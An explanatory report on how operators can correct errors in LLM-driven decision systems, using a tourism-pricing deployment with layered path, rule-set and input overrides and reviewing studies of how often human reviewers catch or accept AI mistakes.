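# Human override in LLM-driven decision systems: which errors operators should be able to correct, and how the interface lets them

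## What is an LLM-driven decision system, and where can it go wrong?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to read and produce language. Some organisations now use one in software that handles routine decisions, such as what a booking costs, whether a medical bill is in order, or whether a supplier's offer meets the conditions of a tender. The LLM takes requests in everyday language and applies rules from documents written for people. An operator, the staff member who works with the system's output case by case, can change the result.

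An LLM-driven decision system is more tightly organised than a chatbot. It takes every case through a series of steps, some of which need no LLM. Each step can fail in its own way, so the steps matter to anyone who has to correct the result.

### From request to decision

In an invented example, a travel agent writes to a boat company to book a trip for a group of 42. The company's standard tariff is 60 yuan per person for groups of 40 or more, 70 for groups of 20 to 39, and 85 for smaller groups. The company also has a contract with one agency at 55 yuan per person, but it does not apply to this booking. The right price is therefore 42 × 60 = 2,520 yuan. A typical system would reach this price as follows.

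1. Intake. The message arrives as an email, a form or a screenshot from a phone, and software turns it into text.
2. Extraction of facts. The system picks out what the decision depends on: a boat trip, a date, the name of the agency, 42 people.
3. Choice of rule set. A rule set is one complete policy that can decide a case by itself. The boat company has two, the standard tariff and the agency contract.
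4. Choice of path. Designers can write a rule set as a condition tree, a set of branching conditions in which each route from top to bottom ends in one outcome. Each such route is a path. The tariff has three, and this group belongs on the one for 40 or more.
5. Calculation. 42 times 60.
6. Action. The quote goes out to the agent.

Other fields vary this order slightly. The procurement system in *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) has no price to calculate. An LLM looks for evidence in the text of an offer, hand-coded rules determine whether the offer is valid, and the system suggests either rejecting an invalid offer outright or flagging it for a person.

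### Which steps suit an LLM

The LLM is useful in these systems for extracting facts from text. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) first used hand-written rules to extract the established facts from criminal-court opinions, but they were insufficient because nobody can list every wording a judge might use. An LLM handled the variety. It occasionally made up text, especially around special characters and rare legal terms, and a check against the source document removed what it had invented. However, such a check can miss a value that appears in the source with a different meaning. If the agent's message says the boat trip is on the 24th, a record of 24 passengers will pass the check because "24" appears in the message.

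Calculation belongs in a deterministic engine, which is ordinary software that gives the same result for the same inputs with no LLM involved. It calculates without error and at almost no cost. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested added long numbers poorly, mostly because the model misaligned the digits or carried a 1 wrongly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave multiplication problems to small models without tools. One model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they would look reasonable on an invoice.

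A current model may well get 42 × 60 right. Commercial LLMs have improved at arithmetic and often pass larger sums to a calculator, as Bolton and his co-authors acknowledge, though they still make mistakes. But other software already does this step without error, so using an LLM for it adds even a small risk for no benefit.

The choice of rule set and path is harder to assign. Software can match dates and customer codes easily, but conditions written in prose are harder, and LLMs have a mixed record with them. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on nested exceptions of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented spacecraft-certification law. Rerunning the seven failed cases ten times each produced 70 wrong answers, so a second attempt would not have caught the errors.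 A prompt that warned the model about the problem cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful acceptances.

By April the error rate on the same cases had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, though the model's name had not changed. Any operator training based on March's list of mistakes was probably out of date.

Simpson and his colleagues conclude that an LLM should write the rules once, from the source documents, and that software should then apply them. Their company makes such software. Its engine scored perfectly on their own 225 scenarios, as it was bound to, because it executes the same rules that define the right answers. Their test on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks, is better evidence, and the engine also beat three frontier models there. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, choose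 the same design for its consistency. They screened 4,500 start-up founders, and point out that an LLM may answer the same question about the same founder differently on different runs. Code gives the same answer each time, and an analyst can read it and disagree with it. However, their data on founders was already structured, whereas a travel agent's message still has to be turned into structured data before code can apply the rules.

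An LLM can spoil the result just by misreading the input. *PricingLogic* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of using an LLM to price tourism bookings under real pricing policies. On the hardest bookings under standard tariffs, Claude Sonnet 4 got 52.5% right when it worked out the price directly, 60% when it turned the policies into code and fed each order's facts to that code, and 62.5% when it fed the facts to code that humans had written and verified. Even with the verified code, more than a third of the prices were wrong because the model gave the code the wrong facts.

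These scores are dated, as are those in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), where the models of the time completed under a third of simplified US tax returns correctly. They used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. Newer models would probably do much better. But even with newer models, good software at the end of the pipeline cannot correct a wrong fact introduced at the beginning.

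Designers have therefore tended to split the work between software and the LLM. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026), software checks whether a bill includes an item more times than allowed or combines items that can't be billed together, and an LLM judges only whether the case notes support the item. The system records the basis for each result and returns "not evaluable" instead of guessing when no rule applies. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in a deployed tourism-pricing system, where the LLM extracts facts and selects paths and software does all the arithmetic.

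### Earlier systems that people could correct

Experts could question and correct decision software long before LLMs. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, asked a physician questions about a patient and recommended treatment for the infection. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three components: one for the consultation, one to explain the program's conclusions, and one that let experts update its knowledge. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program he built to help with these updates, and prints a session from December 1975.

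In the session, MYCIN has named two likely bacteria, and the expert says that one is wrong and two others are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the disputed conclusion. That rule applied only because MYCIN had not identified the organism's family, and no rule could have identified it in this case because Davis had deleted the one that would have, to stage the demonstration. The expert types a new rule in English, corrects errors in the program's interpretation of it, and gives a reason for the change. TEIRESIAS checks the rule for contradictions and reruns the whole case from the stored answers. All three errors disappear, but the expert must still confirm before the program continues.

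An operator today would want much of what MYCIN offered: a way to see the rule, change it, run the case again and make the final decision. But the expert's new rule applied to every later patient, whereas an operator who corrects a booking changes only that booking. MYCIN also relied on a physician to supply the facts by answering its questions. In 1986, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and others turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program, a project that Simpson and colleagues take as their starting point. That program could apply the Act, but somebody first had to put a person's circumstances into its terms. LLMs now do that reading, which introduces new errors.

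*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) still offers designers a way to think about partial automation. An influential older scheme had ranked whole systems on a single ten-level scale from manual to automatic. The 2000 paper instead separates four classes of function, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The boat company, for example, might let the machine do all the reading and still have a person send every quote.

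The match with the six steps above is loose (calculation could count as analysis or as part of the decision), but separating the steps is useful in practice because it makes a designer ask what a person can see and change at each one. Parasuraman and his colleagues judged a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

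### What counts as an override

An operator overrides the system by changing something it extracted, selected or concluded, with the change taking effect in the decision. There are three types of override. In a path override, the operator picks another path in the same rule set. In a rule-set override, the operator switches the case to another valid rule set. In an input override, the operator corrects the facts the system used.

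People also use "override" more broadly. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), lists overriding an LLM alongside redirecting and halting it as ways for a human to take control. For a decision system, it is better to distinguish these actions because they leave the case in different states.

Approving or refusing an output resembles what Zou and his colleagues call evaluative feedback, which judges the output, as opposed to corrective feedback, which edits it. An operator who refuses a price of 2,940 yuan has prevented a bad quote, but the travel agent is still waiting for a good one. Stopping the system is even less precise, since it holds up every case in the queue, including the correct ones.

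An appeal comes from outside the system, when the person affected by a decision asks for a review, usually after the decision has taken effect and often with only a letter to go on. The letter itself may be inadequate. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), existing systems that pair neural networks with formal logic did not verify whether agencies' explanations meet legal requirements. An appeal may well lead to an override if an operator reviews the decision and agrees, but it is not a substitute for an override.

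### One booking, four errors

In the example of the 42 passengers, the right price is still 2,520 yuan. Below is one error for each step where the invented system could plausibly make one.

| What goes wrong | What the system works out | Price in yuan | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: the LLM reads 42 as 24 | 24 × 70 | 1,680 | Input override: correct the group size |
| Path: the LLM picks the branch for 20 to 39 people | 42 × 70 | 2,940 | Path override: pick the branch for 40 or more |
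| Rule set: the LLM applies the agency contract | 42 × 55 | 2,310 | Rule-set override: switch to the standard tariff |
| Calculation: the LLM does the sum itself, badly | 42 × 60, with the wrong answer | 2,620 | Give the sum to a deterministic engine |

The prices 1,680, 2,940 and 2,310 are valid but wrong for this booking. Each passes the automatic checks one would expect: the rule set is in force, the path exists, and the total equals the group size times the listed price. Where a condition is a plain number, software should also detect a mismatch, such as 42 not lying between 20 and 39. But many conditions are not plain numbers. If the tariff had a branch for "school groups with accompanying staff", the system could not determine by a simple comparison whether this group was one.

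The price of 2,620 is only 4% too high, so a busy operator could easily let it through. But software can detect the error without seeing the message, because no group size gives a total of 2,620 at any of the company's four prices. An operator could correct the total, but the LLM could still make the same kind of mistake on the next booking. A design in which the LLM never calculates the total prevents these mistakes.

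An operator also has to correct an error at the step where it arose. Suppose the operator sees 1,680 yuan, remembers that this agent brings big groups, and switches the path to the 60-yuan rate. The system then calculates 24 × 60 = 1,440 yuan, which is even further from the correct price. The operator should correct the group size instead, and the system must then choose the path again. If it keeps the 70-yuan rate, the corrected booking comes to the wrong total of 2,940 yuan.

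Of the three valid but wrong prices, only 2,940 yuan gives the travel agent a reason to complain. The other two are too low and cost the company 840 and 210 yuan. Probably nobody will mention them unless the operator rereads the message and checks which contract applies.

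## What does layered override look like in a working system?

The tourism-pricing system that Zhang and colleagues describe gives operators all three types of override, and its designers counted how often operators used most of these types. It runs at a city's state-owned tourism enterprise, which manages seven scenic areas and sells boat trips, cable-car rides, meals, hotel rooms and much else under more than 1,000 pricing policies. From July to December 2025, the system handled 3,960 orders, 97% of which arrived as screenshots of chat messages.

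These orders were more complicated than the booking for 42 passengers. About 70% were for more than one product, and a quarter included a bundle, a set of products sold together at a special price.

The LLM may read an order and choose among existing prices, but it may not produce a price. The whole design follows from this restriction. Every price therefore has to be in the system before the order arrives, so how the prices get there matters a good deal.

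### From policy document to condition tree

The enterprise keeps a closed catalogue of everything it sells. When a new pricing policy comes in, the LLM drafts a condition tree from it, and every product in the draft must match an entry in the catalogue. The boat company's standard tariff would become a tree with "boat trip" at the top and the three group sizes below it. Each path ends in exactly one price specification, made up of a number and a billing unit such as "per person" or "per group".

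The tree keeps its branching conditions in everyday language. It can also hold limits in a form that software can test, such as a group size of at least 20 and a trip of no more than three days. A limit can join comparisons with "and" or "or", and can join groups of comparisons the same way, but it can't nest them any further. Zhang and colleagues report that these two levels were enough for every policy in their deployment and kept the limits simple to check and to display on the operator's screen.

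Six validators, which are automatic checks, then examine the draft. They look for the following:

- all required fields are present;
- neighbouring prices have compatible billing units;
- prices are not negative and lie within plausible bounds;
- no rules contradict each other for the same customers and dates;
- every product name exists in the catalogue;
- the limits follow the two-level format.

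Drafts that fail any of the six checks go to manual review. The rest still need a person's approval before publication, and a tourism manager with no technical training can give it.

None of the six checks compares the numbers in the tree with those in the policy document. If the document lists a boat trip at 60 yuan and the LLM copies 66, the draft will pass because 66 is also a plausible price. So the LLM does handle prices at this one stage, and the manager is the only safeguard against a copying error.

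Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the drafts, reasoning that an unpublished draft never prices an order, but they also give no error rate for the published trees. Onboarding a policy takes about a minute, down from about 20 when a developer had to code each one. A minute leaves little time to compare a sizable tree with its source. With more than 1,000 policies and fewer than 4,000 orders, many trees can have priced only a few orders, so a wrong number in one of them could go unnoticed for months.

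### From screenshot to price

Order handling resembles the boat company's six steps, with an extra step for bundles.

1. Facts. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text, reads the screenshot. The LLM then extracts the products, the travel dates, the group size and other details. The operator can see and edit all of these fields before the system goes any further.
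2. Bundles. Software lists the feasible ways to make up the order from bundles and single products.
3. Rule sets. Software keeps only the condition trees whose validity dates and customer group fit the order.
4. Path. The LLM compares the conditions in the remaining trees with the facts of the order and picks a path.
5. Calculation. Software takes the price at the end of that path and works out the total.
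6. Confirmation. The operator checks the result, changes it if necessary and confirms it.

Letting software handle the bundles spares the LLM a task that earlier models did badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this system, adding bundles made the hardest bookings even harder. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 17.5 percentage points, whether it worked out the price directly or first turned the policies into code. Each score comes from only 40 bookings, and the reasons for the failures are more useful. Models had trouble identifying when a bundle price should replace another discount. They also had trouble finding the cheapest of several valid combinations, whereas software can list them all.

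The LLM still decides whether a loosely worded order meets a loosely worded condition. The software narrows this decision by first removing expired policies and policies for other customers.

### Three levels of override

Zhang and colleagues number their override levels L1 to L3, with L1 closest to the final price, and split L3 in two. The table below applies these levels to the boat company. For the last two rows, suppose the company also sells museum tickets at 30 yuan and a combined boat and museum ticket at 80 yuan.

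| Level | What the operator changes | Screen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: path override | The path within a condition tree | Price result, with the chosen path and the other candidates | Move 42 passengers from the branch for 20 to 39 people to the branch for 40 or more |
| L2: rule-set override | The condition tree | Price result, with the other candidate trees | Switch from the agency contract to the standard tariff |
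| L3-a: input override | The list of products | A form for adding and removing products | Add the museum tickets that the agent asked for in a later message |
| L3-b: input override | The bundle | A list of feasible bundles | Charge 42 × 80 = 3,360 yuan for the bundle instead of 42 × 90 = 3,780 for separate tickets |

The price screen has a row for each product showing the selected tree, the selected path and a breakdown of the total that the operator can recompute. An operator who disagrees with the path can change it where the mistake appears. L2 is mostly for cases where two policies overlap and both are valid for the order.

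L3 acts at an earlier stage. Operators use L3-a when the list of products does not match the trip, either because the system misread the order or because the trip changed. L3-b is an input override only in a loose sense, because the operator changes how the system has grouped the facts about the order for pricing, even though those facts may be correct.

The operator doesn't type in a price at any of these levels. This protects the enterprise from mistakes by its own staff as well as by the LLM, since an operator can't accidentally turn 2,520 into 5,220. But the operator can choose only from the candidates on the screen. If a manager has agreed a one-off discount over the phone, or the published tree contains the wrong number, no override will produce the right price until somebody adds or corrects a policy.

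The levels also leave out an obvious correction. If the system reads 42 passengers as 24, the operator can fix the group size in the panel of extracted facts, but neither L3-a nor L3-b, as Zhang and colleagues define them, covers that edit. Their counts of operator work don't include it, which matters when interpreting their results.

### Which failures count as recoverable

The designers sort failures into three types. An under-specified order is missing information. In a selection error, the system picks the wrong path. A fatal numeric error is a failure in the price itself, such as an invented number. The designers treat the first two as recoverable through the overrides and rely on the architecture to prevent the third.

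Dividing failures by remedy makes sense and helps designers decide where to put their effort. But "recoverable" here means only that the operator has a way to make the correction. The operator also has to notice the problem and know the right answer. When an order is under-specified, knowing the answer may be harder than noticing the problem. If a discount depends on a document that nobody has attached, the operator can't find the answer on the screen and has to call the travel agent.

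A misread group size doesn't fit any of the three types well. The order isn't missing anything, the path is right for 24 people, and the sum is right too.

### What six months of orders showed

Zhang and colleagues analysed the 3,842 orders that arrived as screenshots. They excluded the orders that had needed one kind of correction before measuring the next, so the percentages below have different denominators.

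| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator edited the list of products (L3-a) | 1,842 of 3,842 orders | 47.9% |
| Operator switched the bundle (L3-b) | 108 of 3,842 orders | 2.8% |
| Operator switched the condition tree (L2) | 107 of the remaining 1,892 orders | 5.7% |
| Travel dates and group size agreed with the logged outcome | 1,349 of the remaining 1,785 orders | 75.6% |
| Unit price matched the log | 2,214 of 2,598 prices in those 1,349 orders | 85.2% |
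| Fatal numeric errors | 0 of the same 2,598 prices | 0% |

Nearly half the orders needed a change to the list of products. The designers do not regard this as a failure of the system, because the coordinators who send in the orders often leave products out or change them later. That is plausible for group travel, but the count also includes products that the system failed to extract. Without a breakdown, it doesn't measure how well the LLM reads an order. It does show how much operators depend on the form for adding and removing products. Correcting the input is a routine part of handling an order here, so the form should be placed where it suits regular use.

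Zhang and colleagues measured the 5.7% rate of tree switches only on orders that had needed no change to products or bundles, which were probably the simpler ones. They give no rate for the other 1,950 orders, just over half of the total. They nevertheless take the low figure as evidence that filtering by date and customer settles most choices of rule set.

The 85.2% accuracy figure comes from an even smaller group of orders. Before calculating it, the team removed 436 orders in which the travel date or group size disagreed with the logged outcome. The filter is reasonable for their purpose, which was to test the choice of path on its own, but it removes the kind of order in which the system reads 42 as 24. The remaining 1,349 orders are 35% of all screenshot orders, and in every one of them the products, bundle, rule set, date and group size were already correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge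 that accuracy across all orders is still hard to evaluate.

The 85.2% is also a share of individual prices, whereas a customer receives a quote for a whole order. Orders contained nearly two prices each on average. The 384 mismatches would affect 28% of the 1,349 orders if each fell in a different order, and fewer if some orders contained more than one.

The scoring is also lenient. A price counts as correct if it matches any price logged for that product in that order, so when an order has two prices for the same ticket, either counts. A system can also misclassify the customer and still get the price right. Liu and colleagues print the price list of one attraction with ten customer categories, and four of them cost 50 yuan: contracted groups, contracted visitors below group size, guests on an accommodation package, and travel employees. A system that mistook a contracted group for a party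 led by a travel employee would still get full marks. The customer would pay the right amount, but the mistake would go unrecorded and would start to cost money once one of the two prices changed.

### What "zero fatal numeric errors" covers

Zhang and colleagues define a fatal numeric error as an output with an invalid unit, a total that does not add up, or a price that no verified path supports. Of the four wrong prices for the 42 passengers in the earlier example, only the incorrect sum of 2,620 yuan would count. The other three are valid but wrong, because each uses a price the company charges.

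These genuine prices can be far from the right one. At the attraction with ten categories, the regular ticket costs 80 yuan and guests of certain hotels get in free. A quote for 42 people could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 3,360 yuan without containing a fatal numeric error.

The design nearly guarantees the result of zero. Software copies the price from a published path and does the arithmetic, so an invented price can't enter during order handling. Counting the errors was still worthwhile, because the software could have had a bug. But the count can't reveal a wrong number that entered the tree during onboarding, because that number would belong to a published path and pass as verified.

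The paper's conclusion also overstates the finding when it reports "zero fatal pricing errors across thousands of production orders". The count covers 2,598 prices in 1,349 orders. The same software priced the other orders, very likely also without fatal errors, but the published count does not include them.

The restriction on the LLM is still useful because it removes arithmetic mistakes and invented prices, which operators would otherwise have to look for on every order. But it leaves them with errors that look like ordinary prices.

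### Who caught the other 14.8%?

In the filtered orders, 384 of the 2,598 unit prices did not match the log. Zhang and colleagues call these path-selection errors that an operator can correct with one click. They trace most of the errors to two causes.

One is a lack of proof of eligibility. A group may satisfy the conditions of several paths at once, and some discounts require a document, such as a military ID or a certificate of local employment, that the order text rarely mentions. The system then falls back on a path it can verify from the order. If somebody later sees the document and grants the discount, the log will show a different price. This is hard to call an LLM error, because the LLM had no information about the document. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by instructing models to choose the lowest price whenever a customer qualified for several. An enterprise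 that followed this instruction without asking for proof would give discounts to people who weren't entitled to them.

The other cause is OCR noise. Garbled text in a screenshot leads to wrong facts, and the wrong facts lead to the wrong path.

It is optimistic to describe either repair as one click. When proof is missing, the operator must find out whether the document exists before clicking. When OCR has garbled the order, the operator should correct the fact rather than the path. The designers' own proposals address the causes better. They would mark the paths that need extra proof, so that the operator knows to ask for it, and would improve the OCR or persuade coordinators to send orders in a structured form.

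Errors caused by missing proof are probably also easier to notice than those caused by garbled text. Missing proof leads to overcharging, which a customer may well report, but garbled text can also lead to undercharging, which a customer is less likely to report.

It is unknown how many of the 384 errors operators caught. The figures for operator work cover changes to products, bundles and condition trees but omit path overrides, the clicks meant to repair these errors. It also matters where the logged prices came from. The system stores the LLM's output next to the result the operator confirmed. If the confirmed result served as the right answer, an operator had changed the price in all 384 cases, and any error an operator missed is counted among the 2,214 prices scored as correct. If the right answers came from somewhere else, such as the final bill, some of the 384 wrong prices may have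 reached customers. Either way, a reader can't work out the detection rate, which is the share of the system's errors that operators notice.

This uncertainty could carry over into later versions of the system. Zhang and colleagues periodically use the logs to fine-tune the LLM, which means training it further on the enterprise's own cases. Operators' corrections are good training material, but if an operator confirms a wrong price without noticing the error, the log will label it as correct and the training may reinforce it.

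*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a deployment with a more reliable source of correct answers. Its agent approves or rejects cases, and human auditors review every one, as they did before the deployment. Their decisions show where the agent went wrong, without extra work. The team uses each day's errors to revise the rules, typically one or two at a time, and tests each revision on past cases. Auditors who see the agent's answer may still lean towards it, but a person who must decide every case probably disagrees more readily than one who only has to confirm a price. The drawback is that people still review every case in full, which the tourism enterprise bought its system largely to avoid.

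### Staffing, speed and a single site

After the system was introduced, the order management team shrank from 15–20 people to three. The average time per order fell from about ten minutes to under two, although an earlier draft of the paper also gave about three minutes.

The staffing figures are harder to explain. At ten minutes each, 3,960 orders take 660 hours, which is less than one full-time employee works in six months, so these orders cannot have kept 15 people busy. The time saved on them is a little over 500 hours, or about half of one person's job. The old team must have had other duties or other orders, and the published figures do not show who took those over or whether the enterprise had further reasons to reduce the team.

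There was also no controlled comparison of the same orders priced with and without the system. The before-and-after figures give no error rate for the old manual process, so the clerks may have made more or fewer mistakes than the system. The team also did not test the system with parts removed, so it is unknown how much the condition trees, the filtering and the override screens each contributed. The closest thing to a controlled test is the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which gave the same bookings to several designs but included neither condition trees nor operators.

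All the evidence comes from one enterprise. Zhang and colleagues expect the design to suit insurance and regulatory compliance, but say it would have to be tested there. Tourism has advantages that those fields may lack. A price list breaks down into conditions that each lead to a number, whereas an insurance policy may require a judgement about what is reasonable, and no catalogue can list every answer.

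Even in tourism, the design may become harder to maintain. Staff decide by hand which policies to merge into a shared tree, so that no product has too many trees. Zhang and colleagues warn that as policies accumulate, this grouping may deteriorate and orders will match more paths and trees at once. The team of three operators would then have to make more of the choices themselves, from longer lists.

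## Do operators notice the errors they are able to correct?

Operators can correct only the errors they notice. The pricing system that Zhang and colleagues describe produced 2,598 unit prices, of which 384 did not match the log. Suppose all 384 were real errors and an operator saw each of these prices before the quote went out. With the same override screens, about 134 wrong prices (5.2% of all prices) would remain if operators caught 65% of the errors, and about 250 (9.6%) would remain if they caught 35%.

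Both rates are assumptions, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports close to the same rates among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). When they thought a cited source supported the LLM's wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%).

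Even 65% is probably too high for operators, because the 48 cases include only those in which the physician already knew the answer. This leaves out people who would have made the same mistake as the LLM and so have little reason to object to it. With only 48 cases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

This is the share of errors that people correct. It has to serve as a proxy for the share they notice, because most experiments record only the final answer.

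### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice that an AI is failing. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI with 96% accuracy. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

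Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected the advice 58% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves before a machine influences them. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, the gap is little more than one recording per person, so it is weak evidence that answering first lowers accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that answering first helps. This group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so people often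 had the right answer and gave it up.

Such behaviour fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against contrary evidence or without checking it. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively add another explanation. Participants lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own error. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

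The experiment was artificial. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, nobody examined a patient, and few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. However, such a sudden drop should be easier to notice than a slow decline.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a 2026 trial by Everett and others in which physicians diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But that result concerns overall diagnostic performance, whereas an operator's main problem is the cases where the AI is wrong.

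### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on benefits advice that comes closer to an LLM-driven decision system. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21 of the 45, so the results don't depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

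Caseworkers who saw the suggestions got 70% of the questions right on average, against 49% in the control group. Even the worst chatbots raised scores by eight percentage points, so a deployer who looked only at average scores would have approved all of them. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on the questions where they appeared. On the easy questions, where the control group did best, they cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers must have known the answers to these questions, or been able to work them out, but accepted the chatbot's wrong suggestions instead.

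More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention. Excluding these participants did not change the direction of the results.

Warning people about AI errors may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. An operator can know that LLMs make mistakes without knowing which of today's 40 orders contains one.

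Evidence from real work is scarcer. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records, so clinicians kept out at most 42%. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm that the investigators attributed to the system. An error that gets past a clinician doesn't always injure anyone, but in pricing the harm occurs as soon as a quote with a wrong price is confirmed.

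*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a better result. In this randomised trial, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (claims the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model identify most hallucinations, but the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any they missed. The cardiologists could also question the model, which corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. An operator looking at a finished price may not be able to do this.

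### Why 7% is not the share of errors that people accept

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a much smaller problem. In the study, 28 pathology experts, over half with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. The AI was a working system but not an LLM. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a type of DNA test.

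In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (about 7%), an expert switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In another 29, correct advice from the AI led an expert to correct an error.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. To measure how well people resist errors, one has to divide by the number of errors they faced. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer for the LLM's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions. That is only 2.3% of all decisions, lower than the 7%, but more than a third of the cases in which the physicians were right and the LLM was wrong.

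The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's help, so 38 against 29 is not enough to conclude that the AI did more harm than good. Some experts would probably also have changed their minds after two weeks without any AI, especially about images near the 25% line, but the study had no second round without the AI to show how many.

### When operators change a correct output

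Operators can also override the system when it is right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the LLM's correct one in 110 of 171 cases (64%). In the other 61, they kept their wrong answer even though the correct one was on the screen.

The caseworkers in Los Angeles did something similar, scoring 76% with chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time, only three points more than with chatbots that were right 80–93% of the time. When every suggestion was correct, they scored 65% on hard questions. The control group scored only 22%, but the caseworkers could have scored 100% by copying the suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest that people could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

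Even in the heart-sound experiment, participants' overrides lowered accuracy while the AI was still working well. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they must have rejected between a tenth and a fifth of its correct recommendations, depending on how many caught its one error.

In a pricing system, a harmful override can make an operator look careful. If the operator moves the group of 42 from the correct 60-yuan branch to the 70-yuan branch, the log records the change as a correction.

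*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) suggests that harmful overrides can be common. It examined bail decisions in which American judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events.

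### Why some errors are easier to catch

Child-welfare screeners did better than most of those judges. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline where screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

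Both studies predate LLM-driven systems and concern statistical predictions. Such predictions do not come with a fluent explanation, so operators may find them easier to resist than an LLM's answer.

The screeners most likely succeeded because they had independent information, the details of the report, to compare with the score. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little beyond the same recording. A tourism operator is somewhere in between. Anyone who rereads the agent's message can see that the number is 42, not 24. But the message may not show whether the agency's contract covers this trip, and an operator who doesn't know the contract has nothing to compare the price with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

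*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. For the tourism operator, a museum ticket missing from the product list may be harder to spot than a wrong price on a listed one.

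The pathologists switched to the AI's wrong answer equally often with and without a ten-second countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues warn that the counts are small and that in real work, time pressure comes from the volume of cases, not from a clock on the screen. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

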